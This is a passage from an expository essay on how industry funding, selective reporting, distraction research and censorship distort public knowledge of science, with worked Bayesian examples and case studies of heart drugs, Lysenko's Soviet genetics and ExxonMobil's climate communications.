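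With 20 scientists, ten patients per study and a true success rate of 0.55, the average favourable study has 3.6 more successes than failures, and the average adverse study has 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair, one of each, therefore averages only 0.5 more successes than failures, compared with 2 for a random pair and 20 for all the results. A policymaker who started out 25% confident in the truth would typically need about 54 rounds of balanced pairs to become 99% confident, compared with about 14 rounds of random pairs or two of complete reports.

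Balanced reporting hides how often each kind of result occurs. Favourable studies are nearly twice as common as adverse ones in this example, but the audience sees equal numbers of both. This supports Anderson's reading of the "balanced" climate reports that left viewers less convinced of global warming, although the simulated policymakers learned slowly rather than reaching false conclusions. A reporter who said that one result was typical and the other unusual would avoid much of the problem.

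### How funding can change a field without changing anyone's mind

In all these simulations the scientists find the truth, and only the public is misinformed. Companies can also affect what scientists believe. *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, by Holman and Bruner, adds a member to a simulated community of honest researchers. This member's results always lean towards the wrong answer, and no evidence changes that. As long as the honest researchers kept listening to this member, the community never settled on the truth.

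One possible solution is to let scientists choose whom to trust. They can compare a colleague's results with everyone else's and ignore those that seem too unlikely. This works better if studies are large. Four successes in ten patients could easily be bad luck when the true rate is 0.55, but 400 in 1,000 could not.

This defence fails if nobody is behaving suspiciously. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses as its main example the heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who had proposed the idea behind these drugs in 1979, also warned that they could make irregular heartbeats worse. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and judged them by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats, which took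 days or weeks to measure instead of years.

Drug companies funded researchers who were enthusiastic about their drugs. One of them, Morganroth, held the same views on method before and after he took the companies' money. When another researcher, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks, organised conferences and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their method became the default, even among researchers without industry money. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

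In what Holman and Bruner call industrial selection, a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results, without influencing any of them. They simulated scientists whose judgement funding can't affect, to rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously swayed the researchers. In the simulation, leaving patients untreated works with probability 0.5 and the drug with probability 0.45, but scientists measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. The company pays for extra trials wherever the drug looks better than it really is by more than a set margin.

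Scientists who use the company's money to run more trials have more influence on their colleagues' beliefs and train more successors. When a scientist leaves, a newcomer adopts the methods of an existing scientist. The chance that the newcomer picks a given scientist is proportional to the number of trials that scientist runs. Suppose 20 scientists run 75 trials each, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. Those five will train 25% of newcomers on average. If the company pays each of them to run another 100 trials, they will train 44%.

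In the simulations, the more the company spent, the less likely the community was to agree on the truth. Industrial selection worked only if scientists used different methods, because otherwise the company had nothing to choose between. Variety in methods is commonly thought to protect a community against shared mistakes, and it does if nobody selects among the methods with a commercial aim, or if the selection is even-handed. But a company can also use that variety to find the few laboratories that suit it.

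### When independent money makes matters worse

Holman and Bruner found that public funding can strengthen industrial selection, even when it is awarded on merit. In their simulation, a public agency gives grants to anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round. A scientist who can manage only 60 gets no grant unless the company likes their methods and pays for another 20, which brings the total to 80. An equally able scientist whose methods don't suit the company stays at 60 and gets neither source of funding. In the heart drug case, many industry-funded researchers also received grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

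The agency did much better when it ignored trials that industry had paid for and judged scientists on the rest of their work. Scientists might resent this, since the agency would be disregarding good work in their grant applications. The agency also needs to know who paid for each study, and the passive-smoking reviews showed that authors often don't disclose their funding.

The company in this model knows from the start how each scientist's methods will turn out, which is unrealistic. Pinto and Fernández Pinto replaced the company with a funder that learns by trial and error. It funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they report, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. It learns nothing about scientists it hasn't funded, so it has to keep making some choices at random to avoid settling too early on a few whose results were favorable by chance.

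Even this ignorant funder could pull the community away from the truth, and if methods varied enough, it could lead the community to agree on the wrong answer. Adding another funder that chose scientists at random made this harder, though not impossible. Random grants support methods in proportion to how common they are, which helps in the model because the average method leans towards the truth. If companies had already made misleading methods the norm, as they did with the heart drugs, random grants would mostly support those methods. Random funding would probably work better if it began before misleading methods became common.

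### Accurate research on the wrong cause

Industrial distraction means funding and sharing accurate research that draws attention away from the harm in question (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025, *Industrial Distraction*). Unlike selective sharing, which relies on results that happen to be wrong, it works even if every result is correct. The paper's main example is Coca-Cola, which supported research on the health benefits of exercise, partly through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Exercise is good for people, and nobody accused the scientists of fraud or poor work, but the research encouraged people to blame obesity on inactivity instead of sugary drinks.

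They explain the effect with a causal diagram in which one arrow runs from "sugary drinks" to "obesity" and another from "inactivity" to "obesity". No arrow connects sugary drinks with inactivity, so learning about one would normally reveal nothing about the other. But once people know that obesity has risen, evidence that one cause is responsible makes the other a less likely explanation.

Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance that sugary drinks are driving up obesity in a country and a 40% chance that inactivity is, and treats these as independent. The reader thinks obesity would rise with probability 0.9 if both causes were at work, 0.8 if only one was and 0.1 if neither was. On learning that it has risen, the reader multiplies the chance of each combination by the probability of a rise:

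| Causes at work | Chance beforehand | Probability that obesity rises | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Sugary drinks only | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Inactivity only | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.656, and the rows with sugary drinks account for 0.504 of that, so the reader should now be 77% confident that sugary drinks are a cause. Then the reader sees convincing research that inactivity is a cause. Only the rows for "both" and "inactivity only" remain, and confidence that sugary drinks are a cause falls to 0.216/0.344, or 63%. The reader has made no mistake and the research was right about inactivity, but if sugary drinks are also a cause, the reader is now further from the truth about them.

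This "explaining away" depends on how the causes combine. If each cause made obesity ten times as likely whether or not the other was present, learning about one would leave confidence in the other unchanged. The reader also may not have been wronged, since an update from 77% to 63% is correct given the evidence. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the evidence is lopsided. Companies choose causes that the public hasn't been thinking about, and the public hears too much about those causes and too little about the company's product. Equally good research on sugary drinks would raise the reader's confidence again.

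The tobacco industry promoted research on asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage as causes of lung disease. Its committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was valuable, and it also gave cigarette makers another cause to point to. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Two historians who studied the sugar case found little evidence that the money had directly affected the nutrition research.

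Companies can also promote remedies that would make their product seem harmless, such as cigarette filters or a vaccine against tooth decay. This usually takes false or exaggerated claims, since a remedy that worked would need no propaganda. Companies can also emphasise the side effects of a policy they oppose, and these can be real, as when opponents of wind power publicise harm to birds.

### Whether real policymakers would be fooled

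The policymakers in the simulations unrealistically give a result from the propagandist the same weight as one from a scientist. A real minister would surely discount a tobacco company's pamphlet on smoking, and even a rough discount would help a lot. In the example with 20 scientists, a policymaker who gave results relayed by the propagandist half their normal weight would need to hear from eight scientists instead of 16, and one who gave them a quarter would need to hear from only four.

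The simulated policymakers are rational only on the assumption that nobody has filtered the evidence. Applying Bayes' rule correctly means asking how likely one would be to see this evidence under each hypothesis, and that depends on how the evidence was chosen. Someone who knew that the propagandist relayed only adverse results, and how many studies there were in all, could even learn something from the results that didn't arrive. Like the residents who relied on the pruned library, the policymakers are careful readers who don't know about the filter.

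Discounting what propagandists say is hard because they rarely identify themselves as propagandists. The tobacco companies hired a respected geneticist, and Oreskes and Conway found that the most effective propagandists were prestigious scientists. The studies they relay may be independent and genuine, and when they are, a doctor who checks the references in a pamphlet will find nothing wrong. Even the people who guessed the value of a jar of coins, who knew that their advisers were biased, discounted the advice too little.

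Too much distrust can also do harm. Weatherall and colleagues mention earlier work by O'Connor and Weatherall in which some apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources left a community permanently divided. And in industrial selection, there is no propagandist to distrust. A policymaker in the early 1980s who ignored every company and listened only to cardiologists would still have heard that the drugs worked.

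Real people may also be easier to mislead than simulated ones. O'Connor and Freeborn cite experiments in which repetition made people more likely to believe a claim, even when they knew it was false. The model's double counting, which looks like a flaw, may therefore accurately describe how some readers behave.

### What a simulation can establish

Critics say that such simplified models can show only how something could possibly happen. Weatherall and colleagues claim a little more for their model, which they call a "how-potentially" explanation because it is realistic enough to describe a process that might really occur. Historians have already shown that the companies used these methods, and the simulation shows that the methods could have been enough to mislead people who were open to the evidence. Weatherall and colleagues argue that these findings together give strong reasons to think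 the strategy was an important cause of the long delay in regulating tobacco.

This seems right, within limits. The worked examples follow from the assumptions by ordinary probability, without a computer, but the assumptions may not fit the history well. The model has only two hypotheses, and its propagandist sees every study and reaches every policymaker. Nobody has measured how many scientists a typical legislator of the 1950s listened to, and that number could determine whether the propagandist succeeded. The simulation also can't separate the effect of the pamphlets from that of political donations or the legislators' own smoking habits. It makes the historians' explanation more believable but doesn't show how many years of delay the strategy caused.

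The models' agreement gives less support than agreement among independent models would, because Bruner worked on three of them, O'Connor worked on two, and most build on Zollman's version of the same original model. Pinto and Fernández Pinto's result is more helpful, because industrial selection still appeared after they removed an assumption that might have produced it by itself.

Some empirical evidence fits these models. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) found considerable overlap on Twitter between misinformation and science, and people who shared misinformation also used scientific work to support their views. We would expect this if people shared studies selectively. The finding makes it less likely that misinformation consists mainly of invented claims, but it doesn't show that the scientific work changed anyone's mind.

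### Remedies

If propagandists rely on small studies, scientists and funders can reduce the number available to them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that universities give more credit for one large study than for many small ones, even if the large study finds no effect, and that funders support a few large studies instead of many small ones. Alternatively, scientists with small studies could combine them before publishing. This may be the safest option, because if only two laboratories get all the money, a company that likes the work of one of them has much more to gain from industrial selection.

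Policymakers can protect themselves by hearing from more scientists, or by relying on a review that pools all the studies. In the example with 20 scientists, such a review would have a lead of 20 successes per round and would count nothing twice. But the people who write reviews also choose what to include, so a review helps only if they have looked for every study.

Neither of these measures would stop industrial distraction, because the studies it uses are accurate and may be large. O'Connor and Freeborn propose that companies pay into a public body, which would then decide which scientists to fund. A company could no longer pick laboratories for their methods or pay for research on only one of several causes. O'Connor and Freeborn also suggest awarding some grants by lottery, an idea they credit to Pinto and Fernández Pinto, because an agency that rewards past success might repeat the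 mistake Holman and Bruner identified. Most such proposals screen out weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. The agency would still have to decide which topics to include in the draw, and companies would have a strong incentive to try to influence that choice.

O'Connor and Freeborn also suggest requiring companies to give context when they publicise research. For example, Coca-Cola could promote findings about inactivity only if it also mentioned the link between its drinks and diabetes. They compare this to journalists' rules about balance, even though O'Connor's earlier simulation found that balance slowed learning. In that simulation, the journalist gave a minority of unlucky results the same space as the majority, whereas this rule would make companies mention a well-supported cause they had left out. A regulator would have to tell these situations apart and respect companies'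 right to free speech.

In Northeastern Global News' *Big business uses factual research to mislead the public, Northeastern study finds*, Freeborn says that none of these solutions is likely to fully solve the problem. Much of the research used to distract people is legitimate, which makes the practice hard to identify, and many areas of science need industry funding.

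## Censorship and what can be inferred from missing research

Someone who shares research selectively leaves the unwelcome studies in print, where a diligent reader can find them, but censorship stops readers from finding them at all. If a ministry forbids a toxicologist to publish a study linking the weedkiller to cancer, voters won't come across it however many scientists they listen to. They may still be able to draw conclusions if they know that the ministry commissioned the study and has said nothing since. How much they can conclude depends mainly on how much they know about what researchers have investigated.

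### What counts as censorship

Censorship of research is the use of power to stop findings from being produced, published or heard for reasons other than their quality. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, use a similar definition and divide censorship into hard and soft. Hard censorship occurs when an authority such as a government, university or journal prevents publication outright. In soft censorship, people use ostracism or threats to a researcher's career or reputation.

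A useful way to tell censorship from an ordinary refusal is to ask whether the same people would have acted the same way if the study had used the same methods but reached the opposite conclusion. Peer reviewers who reject the toxicologist's paper because she tested only six rats aren't censoring her if they would also have rejected a reassuring study of six rats. A government is censoring research if it cuts only the laboratory whose results it dislikes, but not if it halves every research budget. A ministry can reasonably ask its scientists to refer journalists to a press office, provided the office doesn't withhold or reword findings because they are awkward, as critics say several governments have done with climate research.

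Some cases are less clear. An editor who rejects a paper as too dull isn't trying to keep its conclusion from anyone, although readers are left with the same gap as if it had been censored. Self-censorship is part of the same problem only when it responds to someone else's power, as when a scientist drops a topic for fear of dismissal. An outsider may be unable to tell this scientist from one who dropped the topic out of boredom.

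The test is also hard to apply, because each study has only one result. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment that avoided this problem, in which Stephen Ceci and colleagues sent ethics boards research proposals that were identical except for whose treatment they would examine. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than those to test for discrimination against women or minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but didn't apply them consistently. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from a single rejection letter. For the same reason, an author whose paper deserved rejection may sincerely believe that the journal censored it.

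### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

Censorship can hide existing findings, stop researchers from making new ones, and silence critics who would have pointed out mistakes. All three happened in Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who became president of the country's agricultural academy in 1938.

Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, describe how Lysenko rose by promising quick results during a farming crisis. His best-known technique, vernalisation, meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and then sowing them in spring. Leading plant scientists called it promising but wanted thorough tests first. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to adopt it anyway. Lysenko also believed that such treatment changed a plant's heredity, and his school denied that genes existed.

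Most geneticists opposed Lysenko, at great risk. Between 1936 and 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. In 1940 they arrested Nikolai Vavilov, who had built a unique collection of the world's crop seeds, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, Soviet biologists continued to teach and research genetics and to criticise Lysenko until 1948.

In August of that year the academy held a week-long meeting. Stalin had approved it and edited the main speech. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had endorsed his report. Three of the eight recanted on the spot, and four more did so later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

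The state printed 200,000 copies of the proceedings. The speeches ran about six to one in Lysenko's favour, but they were not a reliable survey of expert opinion, because experts who know that dissent could end their careers will mostly agree whatever the truth is.

Later that month the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. The universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or rank. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost their mutant strains. Genetics didn't fully return to Soviet teaching and research until after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also backed Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

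The effect on harvests is harder to establish. By 1935 vernalisation had proved too laborious to be practical, and it sometimes did harm by reducing germination. In 1948 Lysenko promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual 700 to 800, but it never did. He can't have caused most of the famine of 1932–33, in which about six million people died, because collectivisation, grain seizures and drought had wrecked farming before he held high office. The hunger helped him rise to that position.

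Some breeders also kept using genetics while claiming to follow Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, for example, told the 1948 meeting that his high-yield, rust-resistant wheat came from Lysenko's kind of biology, though he had bred it by genetic methods. Harvest figures therefore combine the effects of bad techniques, war, weather, farm policy and the forbidden genetics that some breeders still used.

Assessments of the damage have also depended heavily on the assessor's politics. In 2014 Pyotr Kononkov, a former student of Lysenko, published a book crediting Lysenko with saving the country from famine. Borinskaya and colleagues reject such attempts to rehabilitate him. There is strong evidence that his methods failed, but it is much less certain how much grain the country lost because of the ban on genetics.

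### What silence can reveal

Economists have argued that concealment should be self-defeating. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but can say nothing. If buyers assumed that an unlabelled box was about half full, a seller with a full one would label it. Unlabelled boxes would then be emptier on average, so a seller with 99 apples would want a label too. This process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

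*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, so his best strategy is to tell them everything. If voters reasoned like this, the ministry would gain nothing by suppressing its study.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. Without that assumption, a seller may be silent because he has no information. Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, shows that if investors can't tell whether a company's managers are hiding bad news or have no news, the managers will disclose only some of what they know.

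Suppose a study of the weedkiller reports harm with probability 0.8 if the product causes cancer and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ministry publishes every reassuring report and suppresses every report of harm. If voters know that the study took place but see no report, they can infer that it reported harm. A report of harm is four times as likely if the weedkiller causes cancer, so the missing report multiplies the odds that it does by 4. A voter who initially thought harm and no harm equally likely should become 80% confident that the weedkiller causes cancer, exactly as if the ministry had published the report.

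Now suppose voters think there was only a 20% chance that anyone did the study. They would hear nothing with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 if the harm is real, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it isn't. Silence then multiplies the odds that the harm is real by 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14. In general, if q is the chance that the study took place, the multiplier is (1 − 0.2q)/(1 − 0.8q).

| Chance that the study took place | Silence multiplies the odds of harm by | Confidence in harm, starting from 50% | Confidence in harm, starting from 30% |
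|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 2.93 | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 39% |
| 20% | 1.14 | 53% | 33% |
| 5% | 1.03 | 51% | 31% |

Suppose voters are initially 30% confident that the weedkiller is dangerous, and will ban it if they come to think it is more likely dangerous than safe. Silence from the ministry would change their votes only if they were more than 80% sure that the study took place. If the weedkiller is dangerous and the ministry did commission a study, publishing the results would lead to a ban four times in five. With censorship, voters who think a study unlikely would never ban the weedkiller, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

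Disorder also helps a censor, because it gives voters an innocent explanation for a missing report. Suppose voters know about the study, but officials lose or never get round to publishing half of all reassuring reports. A report then fails to appear with probability 0.9 if the harm is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so its absence multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.5.

*Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), a retired judge's inquiry into research that British ministries had commissioned from outsiders, found that some departments couldn't say what they had commissioned. Only four of the 24 departments kept central records, according to Democratic Audit's *Government buries its own research* (2016). Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, took the findings as evidence of carelessness more than of a plot. That may be true, but if reports often go missing by accident, the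 public can learn little from the absence of any one of them.

If a state bans a whole field, there may be no results to hide. The ban might reveal what the censor fears, but those fears are informative only if the censor has inside knowledge. Stalin already believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, so his ban on genetics showed his opinions but provided no evidence about genes.

Censors also have good reason to hide the censorship itself. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the Soviet prime minister that Vavilov was trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. In Britain and the United States, where the 1948 meeting was notorious, few biologists took Lysenko's ideas seriously afterwards. Japanese scientists knew less about what had happened, and their journals discussed his ideas seriously until the mid-1950s. Ignorance of the censorship was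 probably only part of the reason, since anti-American feeling and the weakness of Japanese genetics also contributed.

### Whether people draw the inference

In laboratory tests, many people don't infer bad news from silence, even when they could. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders decided whether to disclose a piece of information to receivers, who then had to judge what it was. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted this fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous.

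People also seem to be less sceptical when scepticism would lead them to an unpleasant conclusion. In an online experiment reported in *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022), senders could give truthful but vague messages about a rank, such as that it was in the top ten. For some receivers the rank was meaningless, and for others it was their own result in an intelligence test. All receivers earned more for guessing the rank accurately. Over 2,000 rounds, receivers were noticeably less sceptical when the sceptical reading meant that they had done badly in the test. When the sceptical reading was flattering, they were about as sceptical as receivers guessing a meaningless rank.

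A farmer who has sprayed the weedkiller for twenty years has much more to lose from a sceptical conclusion than someone with a poor test score. Voters also rarely get feedback, since most never learn the results of a suppressed study. The experiments made the task easier than it is in politics, because participants knew that the sender had the information. Earlier experiments that Hagenbach and Saucet cite found that disclosure fell further short of the theory's prediction when the sender was less likely to be informed.

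Majority voting gives no protection here. If 40% of voters correctly interpret the ministry's silence and 60% think nothing of it, the 60% win.

### Scientists who censor to protect others

Clark and colleagues argue that in modern democracies the censors are often scientists who want to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups, although people usually picture a censor as an intolerant official. As early as 1948, 17% of the men and 25% of the women in a survey of clinical and abnormal psychologists wanted to censor Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, and some said they were worried about its effect on the young.

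Much of the evidence comes from surveys. In one survey of academic staff at US colleges and universities, 34% said that colleagues had pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. While 91% were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, this measure is broad enough that it might include anyone who has ever held back a remark in a meeting.

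The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free-speech group that employed at least one of the article's authors, counted 486 attempts to punish academics for their teaching or research between 2000 and mid-2023. That is only about 21 a year nationwide, but one public dismissal can frighten many people who are not in the count.

In a survey of 468 US psychology professors, those who believed that a taboo conclusion was true were more likely to keep quiet about it. Suppose 100 experts are evenly divided on a question, and half of those who accept the taboo answer say nothing. An outsider will hear 50 experts reject that answer and 25 accept it, and will wrongly conclude that two-thirds of experts reject it. Anderson's advice to look for agreement among trustworthy experts would then mislead a careful layperson.

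Darlow and Gray objected in a letter. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) answered that the two had mistaken explanation for blame, for example over the finding that women in academia support censorship more often than men do. They conceded that one survey they had cited, of academics in New Zealand, had a very low response rate and might overstate or understate self-censorship.

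Darlow and Gray also argued that censorship would be unnecessary if vulnerable communities took part in research about themselves. The reply cites the economist Roland Fryer, a Black scholar from a poor community who found no racial difference in whom US police officers shot. He published the finding even though colleagues had warned him that it would ruin his career. His case shows that a researcher's background doesn't remove the pressure not to publish, but one case can't show how common such pressure is or how often it succeeds.

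### When withholding may be right

The case for withholding a finding is strongest when a few people could use it to kill many others and voters don't need it. Publication can't be undone, and it takes only one malicious reader to misuse a method for making a virus spread more easily. Voters deciding whether to allow such research need to know roughly how dangerous it is, but they don't need the method. Clark and colleagues accept that editors may reasonably weigh harms that are extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, such as a greater risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

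The argument is much weaker when the feared harm comes from what people would believe after learning of the research. An editor who rejects a sound study because it might turn the public against some group withholds evidence that bears on the public's own judgement. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* has said it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Clark and colleagues object that this leaves the decision to the intuitions of small, unrepresentative editorial boards, and cite some evidence that people overestimate the harm research will do. They also admit that hardly anyone has measured the harms and benefits of censoring research.

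Protective censorship has another bad effect, which falls partly on the people it is supposed to protect. In the weedkiller example, a single reassuring study should divide the odds of harm by 4. But suppose readers know that five teams studied the question and that journals would have refused any report of harm. Learning that at least one team found no harm should then divide the odds by only about 1.5, because at least one of the five would probably have got that result by chance even if the harm were real. Likewise, if journals are known to reject unflattering findings about a group, sceptics have a reason to discount the favourable ones, including those that are true.

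### Protections

The most direct protection against hidden findings is a public register of studies, like the one that already exists for drug trials. The weedkiller company ran ten studies and published three, which left its reader 97% confident that the product was safe. A register listing all ten studies, even without their results, would have shown the reader that seven were missing. If the reader had also known that the company published every clean result, those seven gaps would have made the odds more than three million to one that the product was dangerous.

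Sedley recommended a central register of all research that the British government commissions from outsiders, and a commitment to prompt publication in every contract. He found no recent evidence that ministers had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. In 2007, for instance, the home secretary withheld research that failed to support a plan to refuse visas to spouses if either partner was under 21. Sedley argued that delay can do as much damage as suppression, because a report published after a decision can't inform the debate about it.

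According to Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017), the government replied a year later that departments could already publish research in one place, its GOV.UK website. But a website that holds only published reports doesn't show which reports are missing.

A register also has to be complete. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then can run more in private and disclose only the favorable results. If the sender could benefit from selective disclosure, and the audience is sufficiently uncertain how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender can't do as well as it would if everyone knew there were no extra experiments. So an honest ministry or company should have its own reason to want a register that covers every experiment.

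Compulsory publication may reduce the amount of research done. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry 2009) models a sender whose research effort is invisible to its audience. The sender does extra research and discloses all of it to prove its honesty. The extra research can benefit society, so forcing disclosure could make things worse. This result depends on the audience being properly suspicious of silence, which the laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt. The foreword to Sedley's report mentions a more practical worry, that ministers who must publish embarrassing findings will commission less research.

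Protecting research that hasn't happened yet requires funders and institutions that don't all answer to the same authority. From 1956, Soviet geneticists could set up laboratories inside the Academy of Sciences' physics institutes, while Lysenko was still advising Khrushchev on agriculture. Archives and copies held abroad help a field recover, because a censor can destroy textbooks and laboratory strains more easily in one country than in twenty.

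Critics need protection from punishment and somewhere to publish. Tenure makes professors hard to dismiss, but Clark and colleagues point out that it does little against other penalties and that fewer academics now have it. They want journals to publish their reviews and decision letters, including those for rejected papers if the author agrees, and to let researchers test them by submitting papers with identical methods but opposite results. These audits would directly test whether journals treat papers differently because of their results, but they wouldn't help against a government that punishes dissent. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance, and he lost the presidency of the agricultural academy soon afterwards. The scientists could sign it partly because repression had eased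 since Stalin's death and partly because the state needed physicists.

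## Oil companies and the public record on climate change

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company's scientists believed with what the company told the public. For the oil company Exxon and climate change, they can. In 2015 reporters from *Inside Climate News* and Columbia University's journalism school published internal Exxon documents going back to the 1970s, and researchers have since collected more. (Exxon merged with its rival Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.)

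Exxon's scientists did good climate research and published much of it, whereas the weedkiller maker hid seven of its ten studies. But few people read Exxon's research, while newspaper readers saw advertisements claiming that the science was unsettled.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 forecasts in seven memos and five papers dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

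"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" compared each of 16 forecasts reported by the company's scientists with the temperatures measured from its publication to 2019. Ten were statistically consistent with those measurements, four predicted too little warming and two predicted too much. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government models from the same era.

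They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no more accurate than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's 16 forecasts averaged 67% and the 18 outside models 69%. The three forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

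A model can get the temperature right for the wrong reason, for instance by assuming too much carbon dioxide but responding to it too weakly. To check for this, Supran and colleagues calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The extra heating from a rise in carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, is 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration), so a doubling adds about 3.7. If two models forecast 0.6°C of warming, but one assumes that carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million and the other assumes a rise to 450, the extra heating is 1.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The models therefore imply 2.2°C and 1.5°C of warming per doubling. On this measure, 12 of the 16 forecasts were consistent with observations.

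These results are impressive, but they don't show that anyone at Exxon was certain. A forecast with a wide margin of error passes a consistency test more easily, and the company's margins were slightly wider than those of outside scientists (21% compared with 16%). In an internal briefing from 1982, the company estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It also said that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that warming had begun, and that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995.

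That caution was reasonable and turned out to be about right. Ten internal reports and one published paper estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that there was a discernible human influence on the climate. Exxon's scientists therefore knew roughly what other climate scientists knew. But they had built most of their models with academics, so their agreement with outside researchers was not fully independent confirmation.

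### What the public read

From 1972 to 2001, Mobil and then ExxonMobil bought space every Thursday on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for "advertorials", advertisements written like editorials. A slide presentation by Supran gives their price as $31,000 each.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 36 of these advertisements with 151 other company documents. They checked, among other things, whether each document accepted that global warming was real and human-caused. The table shows the results, with percentages based only on documents that took a position.

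| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. One from 1997 said the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that might harm economies. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) added more advertisements from newspaper archives. With these included, 28 of the 39 that took a position between 1989 and 2004 (72%) expressed doubt, and eight accepted human-caused warming.

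The figure for internal documents depends on what counts as doubt. Doubting that the planet was warming was reasonable in 1980, so the researchers counted such doubts only after 1990 and doubts about the human cause only after 1995, the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion. Without these allowances, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position simply accepted human-caused warming, while 61% mixed acceptance with doubt and 22% expressed doubt alone. Nearly all the internal documents dated from before the 1990 IPCC report, so they provide little evidence of what managers thought when most of the advertorials appeared.

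The peer-reviewed papers give a fairer comparison because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials. In 2004, one company paper discussed storing carbon dioxide as a way to limit climate change. An advertorial that year said scientific uncertainties still prevented objective, quantitative conclusions about the human role in recent warming. Supran and Oreskes estimate that the scientific articles had tens to hundreds of readers on average, while the newspapers that ran the advertorials could reach millions.

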